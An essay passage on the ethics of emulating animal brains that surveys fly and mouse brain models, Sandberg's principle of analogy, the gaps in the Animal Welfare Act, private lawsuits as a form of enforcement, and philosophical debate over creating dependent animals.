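An emulated mouse couldn't tell a monitor that something was wrong, as the widow's husband could, and it couldn't sign a contract or ask to move to another host. Yet animals will probably face these problems before people do, because their brains are smaller and researchers don't ask their permission before slicing their brains. Researchers already run simple models of animal brains, and anyone can download the wiring diagram of a fly's brain.

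### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but Bradley and Saad note that after years of failure, researchers have only recently begun to simulate its whole nervous system, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviour.

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 has a much larger brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, according to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, and the model computes how the rest of the brain responds. A few of the neurons that carry commands to the body then steer movement routines that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. The fly follows a taste to its food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and eats. It largely lacks hormones, learning and internal states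 such as hunger, and uses only a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands in a real fly.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a fly's brain controls its body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a virtual fly's body to a model of a worm's nervous system and trained the two together until the fly walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Minnick and colleagues' untrained fly is more convincing, because it got much worse at finding odours when they shuffled its wiring.

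The most detailed mouse model covers only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Asimov Press, and nobody has mapped one completely, so the model can't be a copy of any particular mouse. The Allen Institute, a partner in the project, has released pictures of the virtual cortex at rest. The model has no body. The researchers hope to use it to watch Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread through a brain, and to study consciousness.

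Some of the people running these models aren't scientists. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, described how programmers had it playing video games within days. One of them connected it to the shooting game Doom and sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells whenever the fly took damage, as a kind of punishment. After someone online compared such experiments to torture, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations don't use the brain to get from sensation to movement.

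Mineault is probably right about these models, but the people who build them have said little about what would change the answer. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave ethics and consciousness out of their report, and Eon's account of its fly lists many limitations without mentioning welfare. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. A group that small could still agree on rules before anyone makes a convincing mouse emulation, although the fly playing Doom suggests that outsiders could soon ignore those rules.

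### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy, under which people should treat an emulation as having the same mental properties as the animal it copies unless they have reason to think otherwise. Mice feel pain, so a laboratory should assume that an emulated mouse does too. The burden is on a researcher who wants to give it epilepsy to explain why it wouldn't suffer. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) defended this caution on the ground that we can't know whether such an emulation feels anything. An experiment too painful for a live animal may also be too painful for a virtual one.

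How much the principle requires depends on what counts as a reason to think otherwise. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a view on which consciousness is biological, so any departure from living systems is a reason for doubt. If that general doubt were enough, the principle would protect no emulation, since none is alive. The principle is more useful if only specific reasons count. For example, Eon's fly largely lacks the internal states that make a real fly's situation better or worse for the animal, which is a specific reason to doubt that the emulation can suffer. That reason would not apply to an emulated mouse that had those states and learned to avoid whatever hurt it.

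Applying the principle also requires a way to tell an emulation from something that only looks like one. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the publicity about Eon's fly by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Both are concerned with scientific claims, but the same tests would help an ethics committee decide when a model had become enough like a mouse to need protection.

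Sandberg's talk was partly about how computer models could spare real animals by replacing many experiments on them. Whether this reduces suffering depends on how many times people run the model. Suppose an emulated mouse has a 10% chance of feeling pain, and a laboratory uses it in place of 100 live mice. If the laboratory runs it 100 times, the expected number of suffering animals falls from 100 to 10. But if each run is so cheap that the laboratory does 10,000, the expected number rises to 1,000.

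### The stray kittens

Chomanski adapts his genie story to animals in a case he calls STRAYS. All the stray kittens and puppies in a city have a condition that will kill them before they can experience anything as good or bad. A genie offers to save them by placing them as pets with willing families, which is the only way to keep them alive.

His verdicts match those in the earlier genie stories. Accepting the offer is obviously permissible if everyone is just and obviously wrong if people are cruel. In the real world, accepting is easier to justify the more institutions give selfish people reasons to treat the animals well.

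The case is generous to anyone who makes animal emulations. Like Balthasar's embryo, the kittens already exist and need rescuing, and they go to families who want pets. The first emulated mice will go to laboratories, some of which will want them in order to make them ill. In a closer case, the genie would offer the kittens to a drug company that needed animals with epilepsy. Even people who would be very kind to a pet might then seriously harm the kittens, because that would be the purpose of having them.

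### The record of animal protection

People have long had power over laboratory animals, so there is better evidence about how they are likely to treat animal emulations than about how they are likely to treat human ones. Chomanski examines the Animal Welfare Act, the main American law on laboratory animals, and doubts that extending it to emulations would do much good.

His first reason is that the Act leaves out most of the animals that need it. It doesn't cover farm animals used for food, or rats and mice bred for research. In 2021, the laboratory veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated that American laboratories use about 111 million rats and mice a year, more than 99% of all the mammals they use. Other estimates are far lower, but rats and mice are still the great majority in them. The Act also applies only to warm-blooded animals, so it doesn't protect flies, and a court would have trouble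 applying it to a computer program.

Not all rules on animal research make these exclusions. European law covers laboratory mice and rats, as well as octopuses. In the United States, researchers who receive federal health funding must follow separate rules that cover all vertebrates, including mice. But those rules wouldn't bind a private company that paid for its own emulations.

Chomanski's second reason is that officials don't enforce the Act well even for the animals it covers. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Auditors found that the department had set penalties an average of 86% below the legal maximum. Its inspectors had also made at least 500 visits to 107 research facilities that had not handled covered animals for more than two years.

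Enforcement can work when the public cares about the victims. In 2022, the Justice Department sued a company called Envigo over its treatment of beagles at a breeding site in Virginia, and about 4,000 dogs went to new homes. Two years later, Envigo companies pleaded guilty to breaking animal welfare and water pollution laws and agreed to pay more than $35 million. But before the lawsuit, government inspectors had repeatedly cited the company for months while it went on breeding dogs.

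Chomanski also cites the legal scholar Justin Marceau, who argued in 2018 that the Act actually harms animals. A weak law could do this by reassuring the public, or by letting a laboratory defend itself on the ground that it broke no rules. The record as a whole suggests that animal emulations would get the protection people want for the species they copy, not that protecting them is hopeless. An emulated beagle might do fairly well, but an emulated mouse would probably do badly. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, nobody could call the mouse's treatment unequal, because real mice do badly too. A society can accept what the principle implies about an emulated mouse's feelings and change nothing if it already ignores the pain of real mice.

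### Suing on an animal's behalf

Chomanski would prefer competing protection agencies, but he admits that they probably wouldn't work for animals. An emulated dog can't choose an agency, sign a contract or apply for citizenship. It also can't explain what is wrong, and he thinks its consciousness may be even harder to establish than a human emulation's.

He would instead let other people sue anyone who abuses an animal emulation and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter creators from abuse, and the reward would encourage outsiders to look for it. The US False Claims Act already does something similar for fraud against the government. A private person who sues on the government's behalf usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Animal Welfare Act gives private citizens no comparable right to sue.

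Damages would have to be large to deter a laboratory. If abusing an emulated mouse saves $1,000 and outsiders discover one case in twenty, the damages must exceed $20,000 to make abuse unprofitable. A successful plaintiff entitled to 30% of $20,000 would receive $6,000. If one laboratory in ten were abusing its mice, an investigator could afford to spend up to $600 checking each laboratory, assuming that a check always uncovered abuse and the lawsuit cost nothing. If lawsuits reduced abuse to one laboratory in a hundred, that budget would fall to $60. Investigators might then give up until abuse became common again, so rewards alone are unlikely to end it.

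Abuse of an emulated animal could also be difficult to prove, because an injured emulation may look like any other file, whereas a lawyer can photograph an injured dog. The best evidence might be a saved state from the time of the abuse, but running it in court would put the animal through the abuse again. Courts would need experts who could recognise pain from stored records of the emulation's activity.

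Chomanski recognises that the scheme creates a perverse incentive, because people who hope to sue would gain from abuse. For example, a technician could torment an emulated cat and tip off a friend, who would sue the laboratory and share the reward. Chomanski suggests that companies might sell liability insurance to creators and help to limit this incentive. An insurer that had to pay the damages would want to know who had access to the cat, and might refuse to cover a laboratory that kept no logs.

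Insurance would also create problems. If every laboratory paid the same premium, none would have a financial reason to avoid cruelty. Insurers would also save money when abuse stayed hidden, so they might teach their customers to keep investigators out. The law could reduce both problems by requiring creators to have insurance and publish their logs, but the scheme would again depend on officials to enforce it. It would still have one clear advantage over the Animal Welfare Act, because a single determined person could bring a case when the government had lost interest.

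### Is it wrong to create a permanent dependent?

Better enforcement wouldn't satisfy Gary Francione, a legal scholar who thinks people should stop breeding pets. In a 2016 essay that Chomanski cites, Francione and Anna Charlton argue that domestic animals depend on us for everything and remain vulnerable all their lives in a human world they don't really understand. They live with rescued dogs and think we have a duty to care for the pets that already exist. But if only two dogs were left in the world, Francione and Charlton would not let them breed, even if every puppy were guaranteed a loving home.

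Francione could therefore accept the genie's offer in STRAYS, which finds homes for existing animals, and still oppose making an emulated kitten. An emulated kitten would be more dependent than a real one, which can at least scratch, hide or run away. On his view, making one would be wrong even in a perfectly just world. Chomanski replies in a footnote that just owners would let their emulations roam as freely as the hardware and programming allowed. That answers a worry about how owners behave, but Francione objects to creating the dependent animal at all.

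Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree with him in *Zoopolis* (2011). They point out that everyone depends on others, especially in childhood, illness and old age. They argue that dependence doesn't make a life undignified, and that what matters is how the community responds to it. They want domestic animals to be treated as fellow citizens, with a right to stay, to receive medical care and to have their interests count in public decisions. Animals can take part in these decisions through people who know them well enough to understand what they want. For example, a dog can express a preference by refusing to go through a door, though somebody has to notice and act on it.

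This is a much more hopeful view of dependence, but it gives little support to people who want to create animal emulations. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that the original domestication of animals was unjust, and that we owe membership to the descendants of those animals because they are now part of our society. They don't argue that we should create new kinds of dependents. Their view implies that an emulated dog would have a claim to keep running even after its research grant ended, to receive care when its software failed, and to have someone speak for it.

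They also oppose harmful experiments on animals, so on their view it would be as wrong for a laboratory to give epilepsy to an emulated mouse as to a live one. The mouse would also need some way to show what it wanted. A cortex without a body can't approach food or run from a hand, so even a devoted guardian would have no behavior to interpret. Anyone who meant to welcome an emulated mouse into a community would have to give it a body, a place to live and probably other mice, and keep paying for them after the experiment ended.
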